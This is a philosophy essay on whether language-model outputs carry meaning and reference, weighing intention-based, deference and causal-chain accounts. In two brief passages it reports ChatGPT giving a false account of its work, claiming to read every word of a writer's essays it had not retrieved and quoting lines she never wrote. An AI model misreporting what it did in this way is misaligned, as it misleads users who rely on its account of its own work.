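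Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention has fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had no good reason to interpret her that way. They add that if Sita could see only that the thing was one kind of bat or the other, it would be very odd for her to say flatly that a bat was stuck there. She could leave the meaning open only if she were repeating someone else's remark, and then the earlier speaker's intention would decide it.

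Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if Sita can see that far only with her red glasses on, readers could easily take the second sentence to be about Sita. With a different background story, Maya might be wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model with no relevant intentions output these sentences, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses, and nothing would have been said.

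With "Malik is quite tall", they think that Sita's intention settles whether she is comparing him with people in general or with other boys of five, whose average height they give as 102 to 109 cm. (They credit this figure to ChatGPT.)

These examples pose little problem for minimalists. Cappelen and Lepore deny that "tall" needs a comparison class, and even if only intentions can settle what "she" refers to and which sense of "bat" is meant, many of a chatbot's sentences still have definite content, including "Ana is ready". Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognize that such examples can't support a conclusion about *all* output, so they add a more general argument.

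### Something in the boot

The general argument applies to every word, ambiguous or not. A sound or a row of letters has no meaning of its own, so something has to tie it to one community's conventions. Those conventions are arbitrary and change over time, as they have with "awful" and "bully", and people can communicate only if they converge on an interpretation. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines which conventions govern a particular use. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines whether she is speaking British or Canadian English.

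Sita can't simply choose to use "boot" for the trunk of a car when speaking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no grounds for thinking that anyone would understand. A speaker therefore needs beliefs as well as intentions. To use an expression to state that *p*, she must intend or want to express *p*, and have some beliefs about what the expression means in the language and how other people, or her own future self, will interpret it.

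This does threaten minimalism. If a chatbot's string of characters doesn't belong to English, it has no standing meanings from which to build a minimal proposition, however few English words depend on context. Borg's formal deduction can't begin either, because its input is a sentence of a particular language.

However, the argument's most important step, the claim that only the producer's intention can connect a string with one set of conventions, is also its weakest. The earlier steps show only that something must make this connection. The claim rests on the example of the boot, but the speaker in that example has intentions, so it can't show what would happen without them. The restriction in Toronto also suggests that the surroundings help determine which conventions apply. If a chatbot has been discussing winter footwear with a Canadian in Canadian spelling, it is at least not obvious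 that "boot" could just as well belong to some other language.

### Implicit intentions

Few speakers could state the conventions they follow, and children speak long before they have any concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which people can have without being able to put them into words. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If a belief that contains the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. So speakers need only an internal representation with the right content that causes their words, which is a fairly modest requirement.

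Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models don't meet even this requirement. One is that the tokens a model processes needn't be units of meaning. A common method of splitting text merges characters that often occur together, so a system trained on English will have a token for "ee" but not for "aa". Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the network loses the information about which units are meaningful. But people face a similar problem with speech, which has no gaps between the words. Stone and Stojnić point out that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or, said over a pool table, "I want to rack it". Hearers work out where the words are. A network might also work out which units are meaningful, and the way its input is split doesn't show that it can't.

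Hattiangadi and Schoubye also maintain that the network has a single vector, or list of numbers, for "bat", whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true only of the first step. The networks behind current chatbots start with one vector for each token and then adjust it based on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić use "racket" to describe how training produces different vectors for different senses. The network has to predict words like "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences, and words like "din" and "banging" near others. Training therefore makes the vectors for the two kinds of occurrence diverge until each leads to better predictions. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an early network of this type, as strong evidence that such systems distinguish fine-grained senses of words.

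Another reason is that the same type of network can process images, brain scans or sequences of amino acids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the network has no way of knowing which of these its numbers encode. That fairly describes an untrained network. But training on English gives a network weights that it wouldn't have acquired from amino acids, and its general design doesn't show what those weights encode.

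They then compare how Sita and a model answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, near the university, and answers because she believes this. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, and the software picks among them partly at random. Sita may also choose freely among different wordings, but each would express the same belief, whereas a model's candidates can include both "Madrid" and "Barcelona". The randomness isn't essential, since the software can be set to take the most probable token every time. The remaining claim is that predicting tokens rules out having memories about trains, and whether this is true depends on what a network has to represent in order to predict well.

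They make a better argument against Lederman and Mahowald with a thought experiment. In it, a community speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were the same as in ours, a model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights and give the same outputs. Pointing to separate vectors for the two kinds of bat doesn't answer this argument, because the English\* model would have the same vectors, but in that model they would be about something else.

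But the thought experiment assumes that the model learns from text alone. Developers now train many models on pictures with captions, and if "bat" meant *teapot* in English\*, the pictures would differ. Even for a text-only model, the thought experiment shows only that the weights by themselves don't determine what the words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, so they can't require the inside of a *person's* head to settle what that person's words refer to.

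Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related reply to the idea that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. On that view, someone means conjunction by "and" if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of A and B from "A and B". A model's outputs may well fit this pattern, but so does an AND gate, an electrical circuit that outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, where the numbers might stand for voltages or for lights being on. They argue that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express propositions, so it can't be what gives a model's sentences their content. This works against anyone who tries to derive meaning from "and" alone, but it is less clear that it works against someone who appeals to the whole network of relations among a model's words, which is far richer than an AND gate.

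### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who holds that chatbots' outputs are meaningless must explain why they seem so meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who knows that an ant made the trail may still find herself reading it, and she will think of an animal or of sports equipment, depending on which sense of "bat" comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning attributed through this sort of pretence *ersatz* meaning, and they think that a chatbot's output has no other kind.

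The pretence can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." In their view, nothing makes "bat" refer to the animal here. The user should still read it that way, because that reading answers her question and may teach her something, while reading "bat" as the sports equipment makes the sentence plainly false. Presumably they learned the average height of five-year-old boys from ChatGPT in the same way, without ChatGPT telling them anything.

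Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) had already developed a similar view. He argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but *fictionally* meaningful, because users treat them as props in a game of make-believe. An actor can use a banana as a dagger to stab Caesar, regardless of why the farmer grew it. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can find it on a map. Mallory uses this view to defend Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched Weizenbaum write the early chatbot ELIZA yet asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory replies that she could imagine she was talking to an intelligent being without believing it.

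Pretence can explain why a chatbot's output seems meaningful, but it explains less well how users gain knowledge from it. The user who asked about mammals will usually learn something true if she treats the output as English, but not if she treats it as a code in which "bat" means *penguin*. The English interpretation succeeds because of how developers trained the model and what people wrote in English, not because of her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that an instrument's readings also track facts without being sentences, and Mallory does compare chatbots with scientific instruments. But somebody devised a scale for the instrument, whereas a chatbot's output tracks facts when interpreted by the ordinary conventions of English. Anyone who denies that those conventions apply to the output needs an argument for that claim.

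Even if a model's output is meaningless, the model might still have beliefs. As Mallory notes, someone can think that a parrot's brain represents things without thinking that its squawks mean anything. The argument from output to belief would fail at its second step, but other evidence might show what the model believes.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as a conflict between three claims:

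- Chatbot talk is meaningful.
- Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their utterances to be meaningful.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi, Schoubye and Mallory deny that chatbot talk is meaningful. So do Emily Bender and her colleagues, whose 2021 paper described language models as "stochastic parrots". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold instead that chatbots have communicative intentions, and that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that asserts things and believes them. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system. They suspect that chatbots have none, since training rewards text that raters like, whatever proposition it conveys. But they deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, for chatbots or for anyone else.

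Stone and Stojnić want to treat chatbot output as meaningful largely so that people can criticise it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised work it hadn't retrieved. When she asked whether it was reading the pieces, it assured her it was reading "every word", and it quoted lines she had never written. They argue that we can call ChatGPT's statements false only if those statements have content.

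Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say this too, since they describe a model's errors as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, but that doesn't make the paraphrases wrong. Their more serious worry is that the same reasoning would make much human speech meaningless.

### Wrong patients and wrong words

Dr. X, in the earlier example, intended to say that Mary should have her medication at six, but he pointed at Jane's room and took the time from a stopped watch. A nurse who gives Jane her medication at seven can still fairly claim to have followed his instructions. That claim would fail if a sentence had meaning only when it matched the speaker's intention, because Dr. X would then have said nothing.

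In another of Stone and Stojnić's cases, Dr. X sends the nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something. That is surely right, but it is less clear that the message meant what the nurse thought. One could just as well say that it was about a school test and the nurse misunderstood it.

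A slip of the tongue can mean something the speaker did not intend. Someone might mean to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." In a quiz, this answer would lose points even if everyone realised it was a slip. The sentence is false because it is about rats, even though the speaker did not intend to mention them.

Stone and Stojnić use slips to explain what makes a sound or a string a particular word. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, which goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and one for a noise, which began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which of them is being used. Psychologists who study speech describe a largely automatic process that sometimes goes wrong. A concept, such as that of a dog,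 activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related entries, such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and later stages supply its grammar and sounds. When the wrong entry is selected, the speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". When sounds change places, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

On Stojnić's 2022 account, the word a speaker utters depends on which entry the speaker selects. Two people utter the same word if the entries they select trace back to the same original coining through chains of people who learned the word from one another. The account explains the slip better than intention does, because the speaker selected "rats" but intended "cats". It also explains the case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought showed the power of intentions. Sita said something false about the window because she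 selected the entry for the animal.

Stone and Stojnić then apply the account to language models. A trained network has distinct patterns of activity for the two words spelled "racket". It acquired these patterns from text in which people used those words, and one or the other is active when the network produces the string. They take this to be selection from a lexicon with the right sort of history, so the output consists of English words with their ordinary meanings. Waves and wind don't select from a lexicon, so the marks they leave in the sand are not words, even if they look like a stanza. Stone and Stojnić therefore reach the same verdict about the beach as Knapp and Michaels, but for a different reason.

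### How much the human cases prove

In each of these cases, the speaker intended something. Dr. X wanted to inform the nurse about a patient and believed he was speaking English. The quiz contestant wanted to say something about cats, also in English. Their sentences had meanings they didn't intend, but that doesn't show that a sentence can have a meaning when its producer intended nothing at all.

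Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore weaken their requirement. They say that a speaker who uses an expression to state that *p* must intend or want to express *p*, but the quiz contestant had no wish to express the proposition that rats are felines. They could instead require only that the speaker intend to speak a certain language, and let that language's conventions determine what the speaker states. The slip is no objection to this weaker requirement. But intentions would then determine only that someone is speaking English, rather than one of the infinitely many other possible languages, and not which word they utter or what it means. It is easier to believe that something else could determine which language a model is using, such as the fact that its training text was in English.

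People who talk in their sleep would be a fairer comparison with a chatbot. If a sleeper mutters "The train leaves at nine", it seems natural to call this an English sentence about a train, although the sleeper wasn't trying to tell anybody anything. That suggests a sentence can have meaning without a *communicative* intention behind it. The example isn't conclusive, because a dreamed thought about a train may have caused the words, and that might satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for an implicit intention. The sleeper also learned English while awake, by using it to communicate.

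Another difference between the contestant and a chatbot is that her entry for "rats" connects to a concept she uses when she thinks about rats. Stone and Stojnić include such connections in their description of the mental dictionary, but in a model they point mainly to patterns that separate one use of a word from another. If an entry must be linked to a concept to count as a word, we would have to know whether models have concepts before we could say that they produce words. Stone and Stojnić don't need to settle that question because they treat the entry's history as enough, but their argument depends on that choice being right.

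Their account also leaves some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's original cases open. They hold that linguistic rules determine what a pronoun refers to once it is clear how the sentences are connected. If the red glasses explain how Sita managed to see Maya, "she" is Sita. If the second sentence merely describes the person she saw, "she" is Maya. But these rules don't determine which connection holds when a model outputs the two sentences with nothing before them. The network's processing might determine it, as it does with "racket", or nothing might. If nothing does, this output would have no single definite content, which is a much smaller problem than having no meaning.

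Stone and Stojnić see it as an advantage of their view that it treats systems alike when their conversations are alike. They imagine a bot with no goals that stitches together passages from a collection of texts by simple paraphrase. On their view, its sentences would mean the same as those of a person who wrote them on purpose. However, the view doesn't treat *all* such systems alike. Wheeler's accidental duplicate would produce the same conversation as a trained model, and a user would never notice the difference, but its output would contain no English words because nothing in it would trace back to anyone who used them. Readers who agree with Knapp and Michaels about the beach will probably accept this result, while those who find it hard to accept have a reason to look for meaning in how a system works now.

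This account still relies on people's intentions, though not those of whoever produces a sentence. On the standard view, which goes back to David Lewis, people maintain conventions by intentionally coordinating with one another. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. Those outputs wouldn't be moves if nobody had ever played chess. Similarly, Claude's "Madrid" can name a city without Claude intending anything, but only because generations of people have used the name for that city.

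## Can a model's words take their meaning from the people who wrote its training text?

People used "Madrid" to refer to the city long before chatbots existed, but that doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's "Madrid" refers to it too. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone can't connect a chatbot's words to things in the world. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land, until it can perfectly imitate how they use the word "coconut". In their view, the octopus still doesn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), replies with a theory of reference that doesn't require speakers to have had contact with the things they refer to.

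### How a name travels

On an older view, which Koch traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Koch gives a counterexample in the style of Saul Kripke. Martha, who has lived in isolation, first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha then asks someone whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

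Kripke's own account, in *Naming and Necessity*, is that someone first fixes what a name refers to, by pointing at the thing or describing it, and the name then passes from one speaker to the next. Someone who overheard the name "Feynman" in a marketplace, and who couldn't tell Richard Feynman from his fellow physicist Murray Gell-Mann, can still refer to Feynman because a chain of conversations leads back from that speaker to Feynman's parents, who named him.

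The people who wrote a model's training text belong to such chains. They learned the name "Madrid" from others, who learned it from others, and so on back to whoever first used it for the town. If a model can join the chain, it can refer to Madrid without having visited, just as we can refer to Aristotle without having met him. Likewise, the octopus could refer to coconuts without having encountered one.

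But Kripke added a condition. Someone who picks up a name has to intend, at that moment, to refer with it to whatever his source was referring to. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, so without the condition his remark "Napoleon is hungry" would be about the emperor too.

A model without intentions can't meet this condition. Mallory, who regards talk of chatbots' meanings as make-believe, objected that the machine doesn't repeat names intentionally and so doesn't secure the chain.

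### Meeting the condition or dropping it

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, summarise the central question of Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) as whether a model belongs to a human linguistic community. Suppose a friend called Luke sends the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His message is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, the words would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that a model's words can refer. They think its output is more like Luke's message, because its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use".

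Membership in a speech community might require an intention, though perhaps only a minimal one. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other mathematicians, as long as Luke means to use words the way the people around him do. According to Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether reference requires intentions that models can't form. Their argument is therefore most convincing to someone who already thinks that a model can have this intention or that members don't need it.

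Koch assumes that models have no mental states and tries to show that their words refer anyway. He distinguishes between learning a name and using it later. People who have known a name for years use it more or less automatically, without forming any intention about whose usage to follow. So for later uses, it is enough that they don't intend to refer to something else.

Learning a name requires more, because something has to tie the learner's future use to other people's past use. In a person, this is plausibly an intention to use the name for whomever the others use it for. Martha can't intend to refer to Obama in particular, since she has no idea who he is. Koch argues that a model's design provides this tie, because developers build the model to use words as people used them in the training text. Kripke wanted to exclude people who knowingly depart from established usage, and a system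 that can't choose to depart from it doesn't need an intention to follow it.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), finds this strategy needlessly controversial and reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers two of Green's objections. One is that networks handle words as vectors, which is apparently not how people learn or use language. Koch replies that his claim concerns what engineers build the system to do, not how the system does it. Green also objects that a model can't see a beach ball and describe it as red, and may be unable to apologise or warn. Koch replies that Kripke's theory was meant to cover speakers who can't recognise what they name, and that a person who couldn't apologise could still use names. Both replies seem right, and chatbots that accept photographs can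 now describe the colour of a beach ball.

Koch is less convincing when he says that a model can't depart from the usage in its training text. If a user types "From now on, Napoleon is my aardvark", a chatbot will readily output "Napoleon should see a vet", and the sentence will be about the aardvark. Koch accepts that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user for the length of a conversation. But then an output could continue either of two chains, one in the training text and one in the conversation, and a general tendency to match human usage doesn't determine which.

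"Madrid" raises the same difficulty, because people have also written about a town in Iowa with that name. If a person used the name, their intention would determine which place they meant. For a model, we can look at causes instead. When asked for the capital of Spain, Claude would still have answered "Madrid" if nobody had ever written about the town in Iowa, but not if nobody had ever written about the Spanish city. That is a good reason to say the answer continues the chain of uses that goes back to the Spanish city, and it doesn't involve anyone's intention to refer. But some outputs will depend on both chains, and this test may not determine which place they refer to.

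In *Reference without intentions in large language models*, Pepp (2025) drops the condition altogether. Millière and Buckner call this an "austere" account, on which mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a name's reference. Pepp's evidence includes involuntary reference and the way children use language. A two-year-old who repeats the name "Rosa" after her mother presumably does not intend to match anyone's reference, but it would be strange to deny that she has referred to Rosa.

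The aardvark's owner also repeats a name, so his case then needs a different explanation. A defender of mechanical repetition could say that, besides repeating the name, he gives it to his pet. On this view, an intention can break a chain, but nobody needs one to continue it. This fits toddlers better than Kripke's condition does, and it makes a model's lack of intentions much less of an obstacle.

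Some critics reject the whole approach. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names connect with chains of human use, and appeals to the designers' intentions instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference to other speakers can replace intentions, which directly challenges Borg.

### Borg's answer

Emma Borg, whose minimalism excludes speakers' intentions from semantics, wrote about language models in 2025. Millière and Buckner report that, for Borg, the historical links that outputs inherit from training text are enough to give them semantic content at the level of types. "Madrid" written five times on a blackboard is five occurrences of one type. An output has the content of its type through deference to the linguistic community. Borg still denies that models have original intentionality, which agency and conscious understanding would require.

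This is the clearest application of minimalism to chatbots. If the community has fixed what "Ana is ready" means, and the model's output is an occurrence of that sentence, a minimalist needs only the time to get a complete proposition and doesn't need the model's intentions. A contextualist such as Recanati could accept everything Borg says about deference and agree that the words have their standing meanings, but would still need something to settle what Ana is ready for.

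Borg can accept part of Grice's account. Grindrod cites Borg's 2008 point that speakers' intentions may explain how a convention arose, since someone first used a sign to mean something and others picked up the practice. It doesn't follow that everyone who later relies on the convention needs such intentions each time.

The difficulty is what counts as deference. In a well-known example of Hilary Putnam's, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms because she defers to experts on which trees are elms. If deferring means intending to use the word as the experts do, a model without intentions can't defer.

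But deference could also consist of one party's usage depending on another's. If botanists revised their classification of elms, people would judge a chatbot's sentences about elms by the new classification, and later models would learn it from new text, but botanists wouldn't revise it to match a chatbot's mistakes. This dependence doesn't require anyone to intend anything on the model's behalf. Human deference may usually involve nothing more, since few people who mention elms are thinking about botanists.

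### What an existing language supplies

Grindrod argues that producing a meaningful word requires less of a system than having a meaningful thought. Philosophers who study thought ask how a state inside a creature can be about anything. On one view, a state in a frog's brain is about flies because evolution shaped the frog to catch flies, so when the frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the dirt.

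Pretraining alone doesn't seem to meet this standard, because it only trains a model to predict words from other words. If developers trained a network on an artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing, it would presumably learn to continue that too. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that posttraining can connect a model's words to the world when raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage should determine whether models meet the standard, when they already wrote impressively before posttraining. This objection is weaker now than in 2024, since developers have come to rely much more on posttraining.

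A community has already given a word its meaning before a new user comes along, whereas the content of the frog's brain state depends on the frog's own evolutionary history. A child who says "Aristotle" for the first time doesn't have to establish a connection with ancient Greece. A model might therefore use words meaningfully even if it fails every test for having thoughts about the world. Grindrod supports this with two theories of language.

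The first comes from Gareth Evans, who had his own reason to doubt Kripke's condition. Marco Polo took over the name "Madagascar" from people who used it for part of the African mainland. He meant to use it as they did but mistakenly applied it to the island, and today it is the island's name. So intending to keep a name's reference doesn't guarantee that the reference stays the same.

Evans proposed that each name has a practice around it, a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add what they learn from dealing with it, while consumers rely on what others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to him.

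Grindrod classes language models as consumers. Through training, they store much of the information that belongs to these practices, and they can rephrase and expand on it when asked. Researchers found promising results even with early models such as GPT-2, without special training, on tasks like recognising the person, place and organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS".

Grindrod argues that the word probabilities a model stores depend on facts about the world. For example, people write "Madrid" near "Spain" because of where Madrid is. This argument is a reply to the possible objection that a model stores only these probabilities, not information about things. A network can also pick up features that nobody has labelled in the text. In one early system, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king"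 and "queen".

Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which one they were using when several things share a name. Grindrod's version drops this requirement. One possible replacement is Eliot Michaelson's futurism, on which later events can help determine what a word referred to. If a chatbot outputs "Madrid is a pleasant place" and then describes the cornfields around it, the later sentence could make the earlier "Madrid" refer to the town in Iowa. It is odd for later events to settle what somebody has already said, although readers often wait for the next sentence before deciding what a name refers to.

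Grindrod also says that models are only ever consumers. That was a fair description of systems that had only text. But a chatbot that examines a new photograph of a street in Madrid and reports that a shop has closed adds information it didn't get from anyone's words. This is close to what Evans meant by a producer, although a producer deals with the thing itself.

The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, does not require the producer of a meaningful word to have any particular mental state. Millikan compares linguistic forms with biological traits that survive because of what they do. The declarative form survives because it tends to give hearers true beliefs. Speakers keep using it because hearers respond, and hearers keep responding because doing so usually benefits them.

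A heart has a function but isn't about anything, so Millikan also requires that the form work by corresponding to some state of affairs. A bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. A declarative sentence works through a similar correspondence with the situation it describes, which gives it truth conditions. A particular sentence gets its function from its ancestry, so it has that function even when it fails to perform it.

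On this theory, an occurrence of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why it was reproduced. A word's function doesn't help explain an ant's trail. Grindrod thinks it does help explain a language model's output, because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used each form. He doesn't extend this claim to a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it.

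That line is hard to defend. A bigram model outputs "Madrid" after "in" because people often wrote the two words together, and they did so because this usefully told readers where something was. That function helps explain the model's output too, though more crudely. It might be better to say that a bigram model produces meaningful words but not meaningful sentences.

According to Millikan, a declarative sentence has the function of producing a belief in the hearer. When a user learns from Claude that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the sentence has fulfilled that function, whether or not Claude believes anything.

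### From photocopies to new sentences

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* begins with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's argument that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with *basic* meaning, while copies of those words have *derivative* meaning. For example, if a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet.

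It is less obvious how this could work for sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through *n*-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text:

P(wordᵢ | wordᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

If *n* is 1,000, an *n*-gram model chooses each word based on the previous 999. Those words hardly ever occur twice in the training text with different continuations, so the model copies a passage, and its output is as meaningful as a photocopy of that passage.

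If *n* is 1, the model ignores the preceding words and draws each word at random. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but the string is nearly always gibberish. Very rarely, the model will output "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that even then it has produced only meaningful words, not a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the process joined the words into one. They find the bigram model, where *n* is 2, harder to classify. When it outputs "Shakespeare wrote plays", the only link between "Shakespeare" and "plays" is through "wrote".

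They then imagine a program that takes a sentence and swaps its names for others from the training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps no one had thought of it before, but it seems meaningful. The words have their own histories, and the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that, in general, a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the original text if the process that produced the sentence is causally sensitive to the right feature of that text. As a rough test, the output should reliably have the feature when the original text has it and lack it when the original text lacks it. The feature can't be grammar alone, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. They propose intelligibility. Language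 models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if developers had trained them on gibberish.

This also answers one of Baggio and Murphy's objections. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and a fragment like "lessness" doesn't seem like something that can have a history of referring. But a photocopier responds to patches of ink, which have no such history either, and its copies are still meaningful because it reliably turns words into words.

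Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that photocopies are meaningful, could say that when a sentence is new, nobody intended the particular proposition it expresses. The Obama example is a good reply, though it relies on our sharing the judgement that the sentence means something. Another difficulty is that many intelligible sentences have more than one meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window" is intelligible whether it concerns an animal or sports equipment, so sensitivity to intelligibility doesn't determine which it means. To determine that, one would need to know which uses of "bat" in the training text led to this one.

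Where the inheritance argument works, it supports the second step of the argument from output to belief, that the sentence has its ordinary meaning. It does not support the third step, that the model produced the sentence because it takes the sentence to be true. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" inherits its meaning just as "Shakespeare was born in 1564" does, and a photocopier can produce either sentence without believing it.

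### "Democracy", "I" and "here"

Like Stone and Stojnić, Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to call a chatbot's false statements false. They grant that the externalist argument, suitably qualified, covers names and terms for natural kinds such as "water", but they think it covers only a narrow class of expressions. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts rather than things in the world. It is also unclear what "here" refers to when a language model produces it, since the word is supposed to refer to the model's location.

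Koch can extend the argument to some words other than names. He draws on Sally Haslanger's view that people can introduce a word through examples, and that the word then applies to everything of the same type, even if the type isn't a natural one. This would cover "money" and perhaps "democracy".

Derivative meaning can cover more words than Kripke's chains can, because it doesn't require a word to refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald count "was born" as meaningful without treating it as a referring expression. If people's concepts give "democracy" its meaning, a copy of the word can get its meaning from the same concepts. So "democracy" is a problem for Kripke's chains but not for inheritance in general.

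The word "I" is harder to explain, because the community hands down only a rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. When ChatGPT assured Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, "I" in its reply might have referred to the network, to the model in that conversation or to the persona it had taken on. If none of these counts as a speaker, the rule gives "I" no referent. Minimalism doesn't help, because it includes "I" among the few words whose reference depends on context.

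Other words on the list cause less trouble. In "Madrid is the capital of Spain. It has several airports", the word "it" gets its reference from the previous sentence, as Stone and Stojnić's rules would predict. In "Here are three hotels", "here" introduces a list and doesn't depend on the chatbot having a location. The word "that" is an intermediate case. Grindrod concedes that theories that don't appeal to intentions often rely on gestures, tone of voice and what people can see, which models have little access to. So the objection identifies a real gap, but it doesn't affect most of what a chatbot outputs about Madrid or Peano.

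Baggio and Murphy also object to the notion of reference itself. They hold that people, not words, refer, using words and the mental structures that connect language with the world. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks, and the difference lies in what goes on inside the reader. They suggest saying that a chatbot's text is *about* electrons without referring to them. Externalists could accept this without losing much. If a text can be about Peano and wrong about him, we can criticise it as Baggio and Murphy want to.

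### Names for new things

Inheritance is harder to apply to a name that nobody has used before, such as the "Marion Starlight" that ChatGPT invented for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald describe a harder case, in which a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses the names to describe it. The parts didn't exist until the model produced them, so no earlier use of a name can be traced back to them. Lederman and Mahowald assumed, but didn't demonstrate, that models would succeed at this task. Models that write software now routinely do something similar when they write a new function, name it and later explain what it does.

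Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the raters, the developers, the user or the reader could supply the reference, and find a problem with each. For example, they expect that models that never received feedback can also name new things, and if so, the raters' intentions can't be essential. They find it simpler to suppose that the model itself intends the name to apply to that part of the picture. They apply the same interpretationist reasoning to "Marion Starlight".

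According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests a more modest capacity, that of having a particular object in mind, which a creature might have before it has any words. A model might achieve something similar by processing its inputs and its own output. This account is no longer austere, since having an object in mind takes more than repeating a name.

Kripke's theory also allows people to introduce a name with a description, and Koch notes that models could in principle do the same. Suppose a model outputs "Call the circle at the top left Zorb". Every word except "Zorb" has an inherited meaning, and together those words pick out one circle. Similarly, the text about Marion Starlight mentions the Committee of Public Safety and an execution during the Thermidorian Reaction, which helps to identify Robespierre. Words with inherited meanings can therefore do much to establish what a new name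 refers to, even if the model has no original intentionality.

The act of naming still needs explaining. A person who says "Call it Zorb" names the circle by deciding to. If nobody decides anything, perhaps the circle has no name and the later sentences about Zorb are about nothing. But not every label needs its own decision. When a shop's software assigns the number 48213 to a new order, the number refers to that order even though nobody chose it, because the people who set up the system meant its numbers to work that way.

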